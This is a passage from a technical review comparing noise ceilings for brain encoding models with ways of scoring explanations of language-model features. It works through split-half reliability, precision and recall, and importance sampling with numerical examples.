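They also found that the formula agrees with the split-half method only if the noise estimate includes changes between scanning runs. Suppose a voxel responds more strongly to a sound in the morning than in the afternoon. An estimate based on the scatter within each run leaves out this difference, so N is too low and the ceiling too high. They fix this by computing the noise from how much the estimated response to each sound varies across runs. On simulated data with several kinds of noise, the resulting estimate was close to the true ceiling.

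Some researchers instead report two plain correlations as bounds. *Linking retinal sampling in neural encoding models to temporal profiles* uses scalp electrical recordings (EEG) with ten repetitions. Its lower bound is the correlation between the averages of two halves of the repetitions, and its upper bound is the correlation between one half's average and the average of all ten. For the example voxel, these bounds would be 0.68 and 0.92. The true ceiling of 0.90 lies between them, but they are so far apart that almost any result of interest would too. The upper bound is too high because the five repetitions in the half are also among the ten, so the two averages share some noise.

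### When a reliability passes for a correlation

Split-half reliability is a correlation between two sets of measurements. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (van Bree and colleagues, 2025) shows that the corrected reliability is the ceiling on a model's R², and that its square root is the ceiling on r, the correlation between the model and the measurements. The paper's systematic check of the literature suggests that researchers most commonly treat the reliability itself as the ceiling on r, a natural mistake because both are correlations.

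If someone repeated the whole ten-trial experiment, the two averages would correlate at 0.81, because noise in both lowers the correlation. A perfect model has no noise of its own, so only the noise in the recording would lower its correlation with either average, which would be √0.81, or 0.90.

Taking 0.81 as the maximum correlation overstates the example model's normalised correlation, giving 0.6/0.81 = 0.74 instead of 0.67. Squaring the ratio makes the error bigger. *Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations* calculates "% variance explained" by dividing the model's correlation by the corrected split-half correlation and squaring the result. This formula would give the example model 55% instead of the correct 44%, and a perfect model 123%.

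The slip also occurs in work on brain scans. Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021), in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, use the corrected split-half correlation, without a square root, as the maximum accuracy of their models. This does little harm when the data are very reliable, since the square root of 0.95 is 0.97, but the error can be large when the data are noisy. Pospisil and Bair, in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, simulated a neuron for which the true ceiling was 0.5 in R² and a model that explained half of the signal. The raw r² averaged 0.25, so dividing by the ceiling would have given the right answer, 0.5. A published method that normalises with the Spearman–Brown correction gave 1.04 on average, which would suggest a perfect model. The same confusion is probably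 the cause, since dividing 0.25 by the square of 0.5 gives 1.

A related error appears in *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin et al., 2025), which describes a neural network from Meta that predicts fMRI responses to films from their images, sound and dialogue. The network won a 2025 competition with more than 260 teams. To estimate the ceiling, the researchers used two films that each participant had watched twice. They computed the correlation ρ between the two viewings and took √(2/(1 + 1/ρ)) as the highest possible correlation. This is equivalent to the Spearman–Brown formula with the square root correctly applied. Dividing the model's correlations by this ceiling gave an average of 0.54 over 1,000 patches of cortex.

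They then wrote that the model "captures 54% of explainable variance on average", but the correct figure is roughly 30%. The 0.54 is a ratio of correlations, which has to be squared to get a share of variance, as Schoppe and colleagues did with the same measure. Squaring the average gives 0.29. Squaring each patch's ratio and then averaging would give slightly more, about 0.30 if the reported spread of 0.1 is a standard deviation across patches.

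That figure is too low if d'Ascoli and colleagues scored the model against single viewings, because the formula gives the ceiling for the average of two. The ceiling for a single viewing is √ρ, which is lower. For a patch with as much signal as the example voxel, using this ceiling would raise the normalised correlation from 0.54 to 0.67 and the share of explainable variance to about 45%. A ceiling has to match the data used to compute the score as well as the score's unit.

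### Trials that differ

So far, we have assumed that the signal is identical in every trial. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the signal varies. The clearest case is an experiment in which each "trial" is a different person hearing the story once. Each person's brain may respond in its own consistent way, which a model with weights fitted to that person could predict. The signal may also vary between trials from one person, if the electrodes sit in slightly different places on another day or the story has become familiar.

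Their analysis covers five estimators. The across-trial variance and split-half methods estimate the ceiling for an average response. The other three estimate it for models scored on single trials, as is usual when each trial comes from a different person. One correlates each trial with the average of all the others, and another correlates it with the average of all trials, including itself. The third fits a regression that predicts one person's voxel from all the voxels of the other people, using those voxels in place of stimulus properties. Researchers repeat the regression with increasing numbers of people and extrapolate the resulting curve to an infinite number.

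The example voxel shows the problem. Suppose that ten people each hear the story once. As before, they share a signal with variance 0.3, and the remaining variance is 0.7. But now 0.2 of this remainder is each person's own reaction, which would recur if that person heard the story again, and only 0.5 is noise. A model fitted to one person could in principle explain 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 of the variance in that person's response, which makes the true ceiling √0.5, or 0.71 in r. None of the first four estimators can detect this, because the variances and correlations that go into them are the same as when all 0.7 was noise:

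| Estimator | Estimated ceiling in r | True ceiling, identical trials | True ceiling, differing trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across-trial variance (average response) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Corrected split-half (average response) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| One trial with the average of the others | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| One trial with the average of all | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

For average responses, the error is modest and shrinks as the number of trials grows, because each person's peculiarities largely cancel out in the average. For single trials, the error remains even as trials are added. With identical trials, the two estimates of 0.49 and 0.61 lie below and above the true ceiling and converge on it as the number of trials grows. With differing trials, both approach 0.55 while the true ceiling stays at 0.71, so even the estimate that researchers treat as an upper bound ends up too low.

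A model can then "exceed" the ceiling without any error in the model or the data. Predictions that correlate at 0.65 with single trials reach 92% of the true maximum correlation, but dividing 0.65 by 0.49 gives 133%.

The regression method can in principle recover each person's own reactions by combining many voxels from other brains, but in practice it overfits. Maier and colleagues tested it on recordings of 16 people who watched an episode of the television series *Sherlock*. In the primary visual cortex alone, the 15 other people supply 4,440 predictors for 1,976 time points. The curve that researchers use to extrapolate the scores to infinitely many people also assumes that the scores level off quickly, and it does not account for overfitting. Both problems lower the estimate, which may explain why so many papers report models that beat ceilings estimated this way.

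Besides *Sherlock*, Maier and colleagues used two datasets in which one person saw the same pictures many times: fMRI responses to 100 images shown 12 times each, and EEG responses to 200 images shown 80 times each. For all three datasets, they also generated artificial data that behaved similarly and had a known true ceiling. The estimators behaved on the artificial data as the mathematics predicted, and the curves from the real data had similar shapes. This similarity doesn't reveal the real data's true ceiling, because artificial data with quite different ceilings can produce the same curves. For an average response, the true ceiling could be anywhere between the across-trial variance estimate and 1.

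They advise reporting an interval when only a lower bound on the ceiling is available. The lower end is the raw score, which would be the normalised score if the ceiling were 1. The upper end is the raw score divided by the estimated ceiling, capped at 1. For the example model, scored on the average of ten trials, the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.67 in r, so it hardly matters which end is right. A model that correlates at 0.4 with single trials from different people would get an interval from 0.40 to 0.82. That range is wide, but reporting a single number would overstate the precision of the data.

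### Voxels with little signal

When the signal is weak, the estimated ceiling can instead be too high. For example, a voxel with no signal might have an estimated ceiling in R² of +0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half. The average is correctly zero. But researchers set the negative values to zero and take square roots, which turns the estimates into 0.32 and 0. The average ceiling in r is then 0.16, even though no model could predict the voxel's response.

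This upward bias affects both the across-trial variance and the split-half methods. Maier and colleagues found it in artificial data with a weak signal and few trials. It disappears with enough data, but slowly. Their upper bound on the bias halves when the recording is twice as long for voxels with a clear signal, but halving it can take 16 times as much data for voxels with a very weak signal.

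The same voxels also produce absurdly high normalised scores, because dividing by a ceiling that happens to be estimated near zero inflates the result. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) encountered this problem in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, when they tested how close the language models of the time had come to the ceiling. Three people had heard one test story ten times. The researchers estimated the ceiling in r for each voxel with the formula from Schoppe and colleagues. Some voxels had a normalised correlation above 1, so they raised every ceiling below 0.25 to 0.25. A voxel with a raw correlation of 0.2 and an estimated ceiling of 0.1 thus gets 0.8 instead of 2. The lower score looks more reasonable but is hardly more informative, because with ten trials, even a true ceiling of 0.25 means that signal makes up less than 1% of the variance in a single trial.

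In voxels with more signal, the best model was already close to the ceiling in parts of the precuneus, an area on the inner surface of the brain, and in higher auditory cortex. It still had much room to improve in the angular gyrus, another area involved in language. The model may be slightly further from the ceiling than it appears if the ten playings were not equivalent, since listeners presumably react differently to a story they know by heart. With ten trials, however, this error in the ceiling should be fairly small.

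Pospisil and Bair take a different approach to noisy data. They correct r² directly and leave impossible values alone. Write P for the sum of squares of the predictions around their average, Q for the same sum for the average responses, C for the sum of products Σ(p − p̄)(y − ȳ), m for the number of stimuli and v for the noise variance N/n. The ordinary r² is C²/(PQ). Their estimator is

(C² − vP) / (P × [Q − (m − 1)v])

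The correction in the denominator removes noise from the variance of the responses, which is the same as dividing by the ceiling. The correction in the numerator removes the small positive r² that even useless predictions get by chance. In a simulation with a perfect model, four repeats and moderate noise, the ordinary r² averaged 0.67 and the corrected r² averaged 1.00. About half of the individual estimates were above 1, which is necessary because capping them at 1 would pull the average below the true value. The formula assumes that responses to different stimuli are independent, so it suits separate pictures better than a continuous story.

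Pospisil and Bair also provide confidence intervals, which show how little can be learned from some recordings. They analysed 162 neurons in a visual area that responds to motion, and compared each neuron's response to eight directions of movement with a simple wave-shaped curve. For one neuron, the curve explained an estimated 5% of the signal, with an interval from 1 to 11%, so it describes that neuron badly. For another, the estimate was 59%, but the interval ran from 0 to 100%. For a third, the estimate was 181%. The data for these last two neurons are too weak to tell whether the curve is right.

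They recommend reporting the signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) of each recording, so that others can judge which recordings are worth modelling. The ratio is 0.43 for the example voxel. The median was 3.5 for the motion-sensitive neurons, but 0.01 for a large set of mouse neurons recorded with a microscope while the animals saw striped patterns. For 37% of the mouse neurons, even about 50 repeats of each pattern did not reliably show that the neuron responded differently to different patterns.

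### What the ceiling depends on

A ceiling of 0.81 depends on the measurements and the stimuli as well as on the piece of brain. It would fall to 0.46 with two trials and rise with a quieter scanner. If a voxel responds to mentions of places and every test story is set in the same kitchen, the signal hardly varies, so S is small and the ceiling is low. *AVID* (2026), a dataset for studying the mental images that sounds evoke, calculates ceilings from two responses to each stimulus, using the formula S/(S + N/2). In several brain regions, the ceilings were higher for stimuli that evoked vivid images than for stimuli that evoked faint ones.

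The ceiling also includes everything that recurs as signal, even if it is irrelevant to the research question. For example, a surprising moment in a film might make viewers' hearts beat faster every time, which could change the blood flow in a voxel. That change would be part of the signal, and Maier and colleagues accept that a model of the film could predict it. The slow drift that Mehta and colleagues found in each scan also recurs, and it raises the estimated ceiling unless the researchers filter it out. Antonello and colleagues excluded the first 100 seconds of each test story because such drifts had inflated their models' scores by up to 20%.

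In the example with ten people, whether each person's own reaction counts as signal depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to predict one person's brain activity as well as possible should count it, which gives a ceiling of 0.71. A researcher who only wants to know whether a model captures what human brains have in common should leave it out, which lowers the ceiling to 0.55. Repeating the experiment doesn't settle which ceiling to use.

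The ceiling is also not a realistic target, because it reflects only the noise in the test data. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues therefore call it a "test-data-noise ceiling" and describe it as one of many possible definitions. Even a model with exactly the right stimulus properties would fall short of it, since its weights are estimated from a limited amount of noisy training data. Ridge regression then shrinks these weights, which can lower the score further. The researchers note that a ceiling that accounted for training set size and fitting method would be more realistic, but that nobody had yet proposed one.

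Chen and Bonner (2024), in *How to estimate noise ceilings for computational models of visual cortex*, propose that noise ceilings also account for the unreliability of the model itself. If researchers train the same neural network twice from different random starting points, its internal activity and the predictions based on it will differ somewhat. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies this idea to networks that predict how authentic an image looks to people. It first takes the square root of the corrected reliability of the human ratings, then lowers the ceiling further because ten variants of a network don't fully agree. The correlation between two noisy measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With a reliability of 0.81 for the data and 0.9 for the model, the ceiling in r falls from 0.90 to 0.85.

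The lower ceiling is useful for finding out why a score is low, but it is too lenient a standard for judging the model, because it makes an unstable model look better than an equally accurate stable one. Modellers can't reduce the noise in someone else's recordings, but they can reduce the model's instability by averaging the predictions of several networks.

If there is only one trial, no formula can separate S from N. In that case, *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses* sets the normalised correlation equal to the raw one. This assumes that N is zero, which makes an encoding model of a real neuron look worse than it is. The assumption is correct for a feature of an AI model, so the formula gives every feature a ceiling of 1, no matter how hard its activity is to describe.

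## Scoring an explanation of an AI feature by prediction

Anyone with access to a language model can compute a feature's activation exactly, on as much text as they like. Predicting the activation from an explanation takes more compute, because a second language model has to read every passage together with the explanation. Researchers therefore score explanations on small samples of text, and the choice of sample can determine whether an explanation looks excellent or mediocre.

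### Explain, simulate and compare

Bills and colleagues ran tens of thousands of 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they then showed the explainer a few of the excerpts with the highest activations. Each excerpt was a list of tokens, each followed by the neuron's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10, where 10 is the neuron's maximum. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a summary of this work, reports that strongly activating excerpts led to better explanations than random ones.

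The simulator's prompt contains a few worked examples with other neurons, a reminder that most activations are 0, the explanation, and a new excerpt with the word "unknown" after each token. Bills and colleagues look up the probability the simulator gives each number from 0 to 10 in place of "unknown", and average the numbers weighted by those probabilities. If the simulator puts 20% on 0, 50% on 6 and 30% on 10, the predicted activation is 6.

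The simulator makes all its predictions for an excerpt in a single pass. However, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that this requires probabilities that the providers of the best closed models don't share. They estimate that scoring is about five times as expensive without these probabilities, because it takes a separate prompt for every token.

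A prediction of 6 is on the simulator's own scale, so it has to be calibrated, usually with a linear conversion, before its size can be compared with the neuron's real activation. The best linear conversion gives the predictions the same average as the real activations and a standard deviation r times as large, where r is the correlation between the two. Bills and colleagues mostly avoid this step by reporting r, which they compute over the tokens of all test excerpts together. The correlation is undefined within an excerpt where the neuron stays inactive, but when the excerpts are pooled, predicting activity there still lowers the simulator's score.

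Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a few random excerpts may not activate a given neuron. Bills and colleagues therefore reported two sets of scores, one on random excerpts and one on a mix of random excerpts and those that activate the neuron most strongly. This "top-and-random" mix has become the standard test for simulation. Simulation is the most common score, and Feldhus and Kopf list ten studies that use it.

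The scores were mostly low, especially in later layers and in larger models. Neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147. Bills and colleagues raised scores by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its explanations. They also changed the feature to fit the explanation. Starting from a random direction in layer 10, they wrote an explanation, adjusted the direction so that its activations correlated better with the simulator's predictions, and repeated both steps. The resulting directions averaged 0.718 on top-and-random text, better than about 98.5% of the neurons. An encoding model weights stimulus properties to match a voxel's responses, whereas here the weights define the feature being explained and are adjusted while the explanation stays fixed.

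A low score can mean that the explainer did badly or that the neuron has no short explanation. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) consider these causes hard to tell apart with any score that starts from a written explanation.

High scores are ambiguous too. OpenAI says a score of at least 0.8 means that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which leaves out how well it does on the rest of the text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the top 0.6% of these neurons by score and found a precision of only 0.64. Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, so more than a third of the predicted activations were not real. Recall is the share of real activations that the explanation predicts.

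The "stop" feature from the first section shows how an explanation can score well despite poor precision. The OpenAI paper credits Leo Gao with finding the "don't stop" neuron and being the first to notice that explanations were too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the feature as active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" still gets a high score because the scoring method depends too much on recall.

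### One explanation, two samples

Suppose that 10,000 passages include 100 in which the feature is active and 300 with other uses of "stop", such as "bus stop". To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each passage as either active or inactive. The explanation "stop" predicts activity in 400 passages:

| All 10,000 passages | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "stop" | 100 | 300 |
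| No "stop" | 0 | 9,600 |

Recall is 1, because the explanation covers every active passage, but precision is only 100/400, or 0.25. For a two-by-two table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the correlation is

r = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here that gives 960,000/√(400 × 9,600 × 100 × 9,900), so r = 0.49 and r² = 0.24.

Now suppose that a researcher tests the same explanation on the 100 active passages and 100 random others. Only about 3% of the others contain "stop":

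| Sample of 200 passages | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "stop" | 100 | 3 |
| No "stop" | 0 | 97 |

The correlation is now 0.97 and r² is 0.94, although the feature and the explanation are the same. When recall is 1, r² equals precision times the share of inactive passages that the explanation correctly leaves out. That share is 0.97 in both tables, but precision rises from 0.25 in the first to 0.97 in the second because the second sample contains every active passage but only about one in a hundred of the inactive ones.

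If the sample raised all scores equally, researchers could at least use it to compare explanations. It can also reverse their order. Suppose 60 of the 100 active passages contain "don't stop" and 40 contain "can't stop", and a second explanation is "the word 'stop' after 'don't'". It makes no false predictions but misses 40 cases:

| Explanation | r on all 10,000 | r on the sample of 200 |
|---|---|---|
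| "stop" | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.77 | 0.65 |

If we choose the explanation with the higher score on the sample, we get the one whose predictions of activity are wrong three times out of four. The same bias would affect an explainer trained to write high-scoring explanations.

### Why not use ordinary text?

Neuroscientists mostly avoid this problem by testing on a continuous story. Huth and colleagues scored their predictions on every part of a ten-minute story, so each kind of passage counted as often as it occurred. This works because a voxel pools so many neurons that its response rises and falls often enough in ten minutes to test the predictions.

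Many AI features are far too rare for that. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through Google's Gemma 2 9B and looked at an SAE with 131,000 features per layer. On average, 30% of the features were active at most 200 times, or once in 50,000 tokens, and half of those were never active. The 27 stories in LeBel and colleagues' dataset total roughly 60,000 words. A feature active once in 50,000 tokens would appear in them once or twice, and most likely not at all in the test story, which would leave its correlation there undefined.

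Using more text solves the problem but is expensive. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical SAE feature is active in less than 0.01% of passages. Even at 0.01%, it takes about 100,000 random passages to find ten active ones. Detection, their cheaper alternative to simulation, cost an estimated $588 per 100,000 features with 100 passages each, using the open model Llama 70B. With 100,000 passages each, it would cost $588,000. Simulation would cost about $3.6 million, even with the one-pass shortcut.

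Gao and colleagues considered precision too expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the simulator, so they used explanations that an ordinary program can check. Their method takes a text that activates the feature and cuts it down to the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then tests whether any word in that ending can be replaced without losing the effect. For the "stop" feature, this might produce the patterns "don't stop" and "can't stop". A program can search huge amounts of text for such patterns with very little computation, but they can't express an idea like "sarcasm". The patterns for one feature they show had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while for another feature both were about 0.05.

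### Detection, fuzzing and purity

Paulo and colleagues think a good explanation should mainly separate passages that activate the feature from those that don't. In their detection test, a language model reads the explanation and some passages, and judges which passages activate the feature. The model doesn't have to find the right token or predict how active the feature is. One common score is balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages correct among active and inactive passages. Another is the AUC, the probability that a random active passage gets a higher rating than a random inactive one.

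They argue that ignoring strength loses little, because a rare feature's variance comes mostly from whether it is active at all. Whether this is true depends on how much the feature's strength varies when it is active. If its nonzero activations have mean μ and standard deviation s, perfect yes-or-no predictions can explain about μ²/(μ² + s²) of its variance. That is 80% if s is half of μ, but only 50% if the two are equal.

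Ignoring position can also hide errors in an explanation. An explanation might correctly describe a feature as active in recipes but omit that it is active only on the numbers. Fuzzing tests for this by marking some tokens in each passage and asking the language model whether the marks are in the right place. In EleutherAI's version, every passage activates the feature. Five out of seven have the active tokens marked, and the other two have random inactive tokens marked.

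This means fuzzing can hardly detect explanations that are too broad. Given the explanation "stop", the model can accept every passage in which "stop" is marked, reject the rest, and get almost everything right, because the test never includes a bus stop. Detection could in principle catch the error, but with 100 active and 100 random passages, a model using "stop" still gets 197 out of 200 right. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests, since an explanation that only names the right tokens tends to do worse on detection.

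People also rated how well 81 explanations fit particular passages. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. These correlations are weak evidence that the scores reflect precision, because raters would probably approve of "stop" too, since it fits every passage in which the feature is active.

Purity, from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, works in the opposite direction. It measures how well the feature's activation picks out passages that match the explanation. A language model rates passages 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express the concept, and the researchers discard the 1s. They rank the remaining passages from most to least active and go down the list. At each point j, they compute p, the share of passages so far that express the concept, and q, the share of all concept passages found so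 far. Purity is the average precision:

Σⱼ (qⱼ − qⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

When we score the explanation "stop" on all 10,000 passages, the first 100 on the list contain the word, so p is 1 until q reaches 100/400, or 0.25. The other 9,900 are tied at zero activation, and adding them all at once lowers p to 400/10,000, or 0.04. Purity is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.28. On the sample of 200, purity would be 0.99, so it depends on the choice of text, just as correlation does.

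FADE includes a real case of this kind. A feature that responds to "under someone's belt" was explained as "belt" but still had high purity, probably because the test passages included few other belts. Purity is better at revealing features that respond to several unrelated things, such as one that was active on the word "each" but also on many other words. For a set of features in Llama 3.1 8B, Puri and colleagues found that the 10% with the best simulation scores had lower purity than the full set. This may be partly because the explainer for these features had been trained on explanations chosen for high simulation scores.

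Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, applied all four scores to the same features, and found that a feature's score often changes with the sample of text. The scores differ as follows:

| Score | Judges | Reported as | Ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | each token | r; chance is 0 | overall scale |
| Detection | whole passages | AUC or accuracy; chance is 0.5 | strength, position |
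| Fuzzing | marked tokens | AUC or accuracy; chance is 0.5 | strength, often inactive passages |
| Purity | whole passages | average precision; chance is the concept's share of passages | position, partial matches |

All four can also miss rare cases. If one in 200 of a feature's activations is on "stop" in a telegram, a test with 100 active passages will probably include no such case.

### Which scores notice a bad explanation?

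In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores by deliberately damaging good explanations. They started with labels marking the inputs that contain the right concept. In the missing-labels test, they deleted half of these labels at random to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they labeled random inputs as positive, doubling the number of positive labels, to imitate one that is too broad. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of neurons in both tests.

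They also took neurons whose function is known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, and measured how consistently each score ranks the right explanation above wrong ones. In the last column below, 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.

| Score | Missing labels noticed | Extra labels noticed | Known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
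| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). F1, correlation and three other scores passed. Correlation was the best of the 18 scores on neurons with a known function, but with top-and-random sampling it fell below even recall.

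Most of the failures occur because features are rarely active. If a feature is active in one of 10,000 passages, adding one false positive to a perfect explanation lowers precision from 1 to 0.5 and correlation from 1 to 0.71. Balanced accuracy falls only to 0.99995, because 9,998 of the 9,999 inactive passages are still classified correctly. For neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall detected the extra labels. Top-and-random sampling fails for a related reason, which is that false positives are often too rare to appear in the sample. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. If false positives make up 1% of all inputs, there is only a 22% chance that the random half contains any.

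Detection usually relies on balanced accuracy or AUC, so this is a serious weakness for SAE features. The tests are only a minimum requirement, and a score that passes them may still be a poor measure. Random labels are an artificial kind of error, but the results were nearly the same when the researchers replaced the right concept with a real broader category.

### Choosing better passages

One improvement is to test weak activations as well as strong ones. Paulo and colleagues sort a feature's active passages by strength, divide them into ten equal groups and test ten passages from each, along with 100 inactive ones. They found that explanations written from only the strongest examples are concise and specific but miss many weaker activations, which a test on only the strongest passages would not reveal. Explanations written from the whole range can instead be too vague. EleutherAI adds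 that weak activations often have less to do with a feature's main meaning, so failing to predict them may not mean the explanation is wrong.

Sampling across strengths doesn't help measure precision, which depends on the inactive passages. EleutherAI considers random inactive passages a weak test and suggests near misses, which activate a similar feature but not the one under test. For the "stop" feature, these might be 100 passages about bus stops and full stops. The explanation "stop" would then predict activity in all 200 passages and get exactly half right, no better than chance. Near misses expose the error but exaggerate how often it would matter in ordinary text, where most inactive passages don't contain "stop".

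Importance sampling corrects for this. Researchers choose the most informative passages, then weight each one to undo the effect of that choice. In the sample of 200, each active passage stands for itself and each of the others stands for 99 passages. The three false positives therefore count as 297, the other 97 inactive passages count as 9,603, and the correlation is again 0.49. This estimate is only loosely unbiased, and it is very uncertain because it depends on three passages. It would be 0.71 with one false positive in the sample and 0.37 with six.

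It is better to look for false positives where they are likely. A simple search finds the 400 passages that contain "stop". Testing 100 of these, each with a weight of 4, would turn up about 75 false positives instead of three. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Top Activations*, do this for neurons in image models, with people judging whether each image contains the concept. An early version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), gives the method in full. Write aᵢ for an image's activation and cᵢ for its concept label, each with the average subtracted and divided by the standard deviation. The correlation is the average of aᵢcᵢ over all images. If image i has probability qᵢ of being drawn and there are M images, the estimate from n draws is

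r ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ / (M qᵢ)

The estimate is most precise when qᵢ is proportional to the size of aᵢcᵢ. The labels aren't known in advance, so the researchers choose the images using guesses from an image model that takes little compute, then calculate the score from human labels. The average and standard deviation of the labels need the same weights.

Another problem is that human raters gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. If a concept occurs in 1% of images, a single rater will produce about 15 false positives for every true positive. The researchers therefore combine several ratings with Bayes' rule. Starting from a 1% chance that the concept is present, three yes votes from three raters raise the probability to 75%. Two yes votes and one no raise it to only 6%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present.

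The early version estimated that importance sampling cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of 30 and the Bayesian method cuts it by another factor of 5. The later version lowered these estimates to 15 and 3. The smaller reduction was still enough to compare explanation methods across all inputs. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best method reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Recent methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they concentrate on the strongest activations and produce explanations that are too specific.

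## What limits the score when the feature has no trial noise

For a voxel, the noise ceiling in R² is S/(S + N/n), where S is the signal variance, N is the noise variance and n is the number of repeated measurements. For a feature of an AI model, N is zero apart from rounding, so the ceiling is 1 after a single measurement. An encoding model's predictions may correlate at only 0.4 with a voxel's response because the voxel is noisy. If predictions from an explanation correlate at 0.4 with a feature's activations, they leave 84% of the variance unexplained, and none of that is noise in the feature.

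Researchers can accidentally reintroduce something like noise if they measure a feature's activations in a long document but show the simulator only a short excerpt. A feature's activation on a word may depend on anything earlier in the text, including words the simulator can't see. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined scoring data on Neuronpedia, a website that stores features with their explanations and scores, and found excerpts of only 17 tokens, cropped around the strongest activation. Researchers can test whether cropping matters by running the model on the excerpt alone and checking if the activations change.

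A score can also be low because the explainer did a poor job. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, changed only how they showed the passages to GPT-3.5. In place of a list of tokens and activations, they gave it plain text followed by the most active words. The average simulation score of its explanations rose from 0.172 to 0.212. (With GPT-4 as the explainer, the change made no difference.)

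Even the best possible explanation may still score well below 1. The simulator may misapply it, a sentence may be too short or too vague to describe what the feature does, or the feature may follow no simple rule. Each of these possibilities requires a different comparison.

### Simulators that misapply a correct explanation

To measure how well a simulator applies explanations, researchers need features whose correct explanations they already know. They can make such a feature by writing a rule as a short program, such as "10 on the word 'stop' after a negation, otherwise 0", and running it on ordinary text. They then give the simulator the rule in words and have it predict the activations. Since the explanation is known to be correct, any score below 1 is due to the simulator or to unclear wording.

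Bills and colleagues at OpenAI made "neuron puzzles" of this kind, which are invented activation patterns with a known rule, and had a person solve them as a baseline. Researchers usually use the puzzles to test explainers. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 19 of them and measured how similar each description was to the true rule, using a model that turns texts into lists of numbers. The average similarity was 0.856 with OpenAI's prompt and 0.866 with the simpler one. These averages are only slightly higher than the similarity of 0.82 to 0.85 between GPT-3.5's descriptions of random real neurons and OpenAI's published descriptions, and most of those neurons have no good explanation. Giving the true rules to a simulator would be more informative, because the result would be in the same unit as the scores of real explanations.

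Atkinson and Feucht describe another test of the explainer in which the right answers are known. Its artificial features measured how close a passage came to a phrase such as "contains sarcasm", and an automated method recovered the right phrase for 88% of them. With a restricted set of passages or a lot of added noise, it recovered about 67%. They suspect that these figures are too high, because the passages came from the same collection as the phrases.

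A simulator's average score on features with known rules may overstate the ceiling for real features, because a rule that someone can write as a program is probably easier to apply than a typical explanation of a real feature. If the simulator averages 0.8 on known rules, a real explanation's 0.4 could therefore be more than half of what was achievable. The ceiling also depends on the simulator. Chen tested two on the same features and the same natural text. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, reached an average correlation of 0.331, and an open model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.194. Both fell below 0.02 with shuffled explanations, so both were using the explanations, but Jev's score was almost three times the open model's when measured by r².

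People can also serve as simulators. In OpenAI's experiments, larger models simulated better but, according to Atkinson and Feucht, still did worse than people. Those models were from 2023, and current ones may well have caught up.

### Correcting for random errors

A simulator model that samples its answers may give different predictions each time it reads the same explanation and text. This adds trial noise to the predictions, though not to the feature itself. Researchers can estimate this noise by running the simulator twice on the same input.

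Write the predictions of one run as p = q + e. Here q is the average prediction over endlessly many runs, and e is the random error of this run. Let Q and E be their variances. If e is unrelated to both q and the feature's activation y, it adds nothing to the covariance of p with y, but it does add to the variance of p. Therefore

r(y, p) = cov(y, q) / [σ(y) × √(Q + E)] = r(y, q) × √[Q / (Q + E)]

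where σ(y) is the standard deviation of the activation. Now take two runs with independent errors. Their covariance is Q and each has variance Q + E, so the correlation between them is Q/(Q + E), exactly the quantity under the last square root. This gives

observed r = noise-free r × √(correlation between two runs)

If an explanation scores 0.40 and two runs correlate at 0.64, the noise-free score is 0.40/√0.64 = 0.50. This correction raises the share of variance explained from 16% to 25%. In brain research, dividing by the same square root usually corrects for noise in the measurements.

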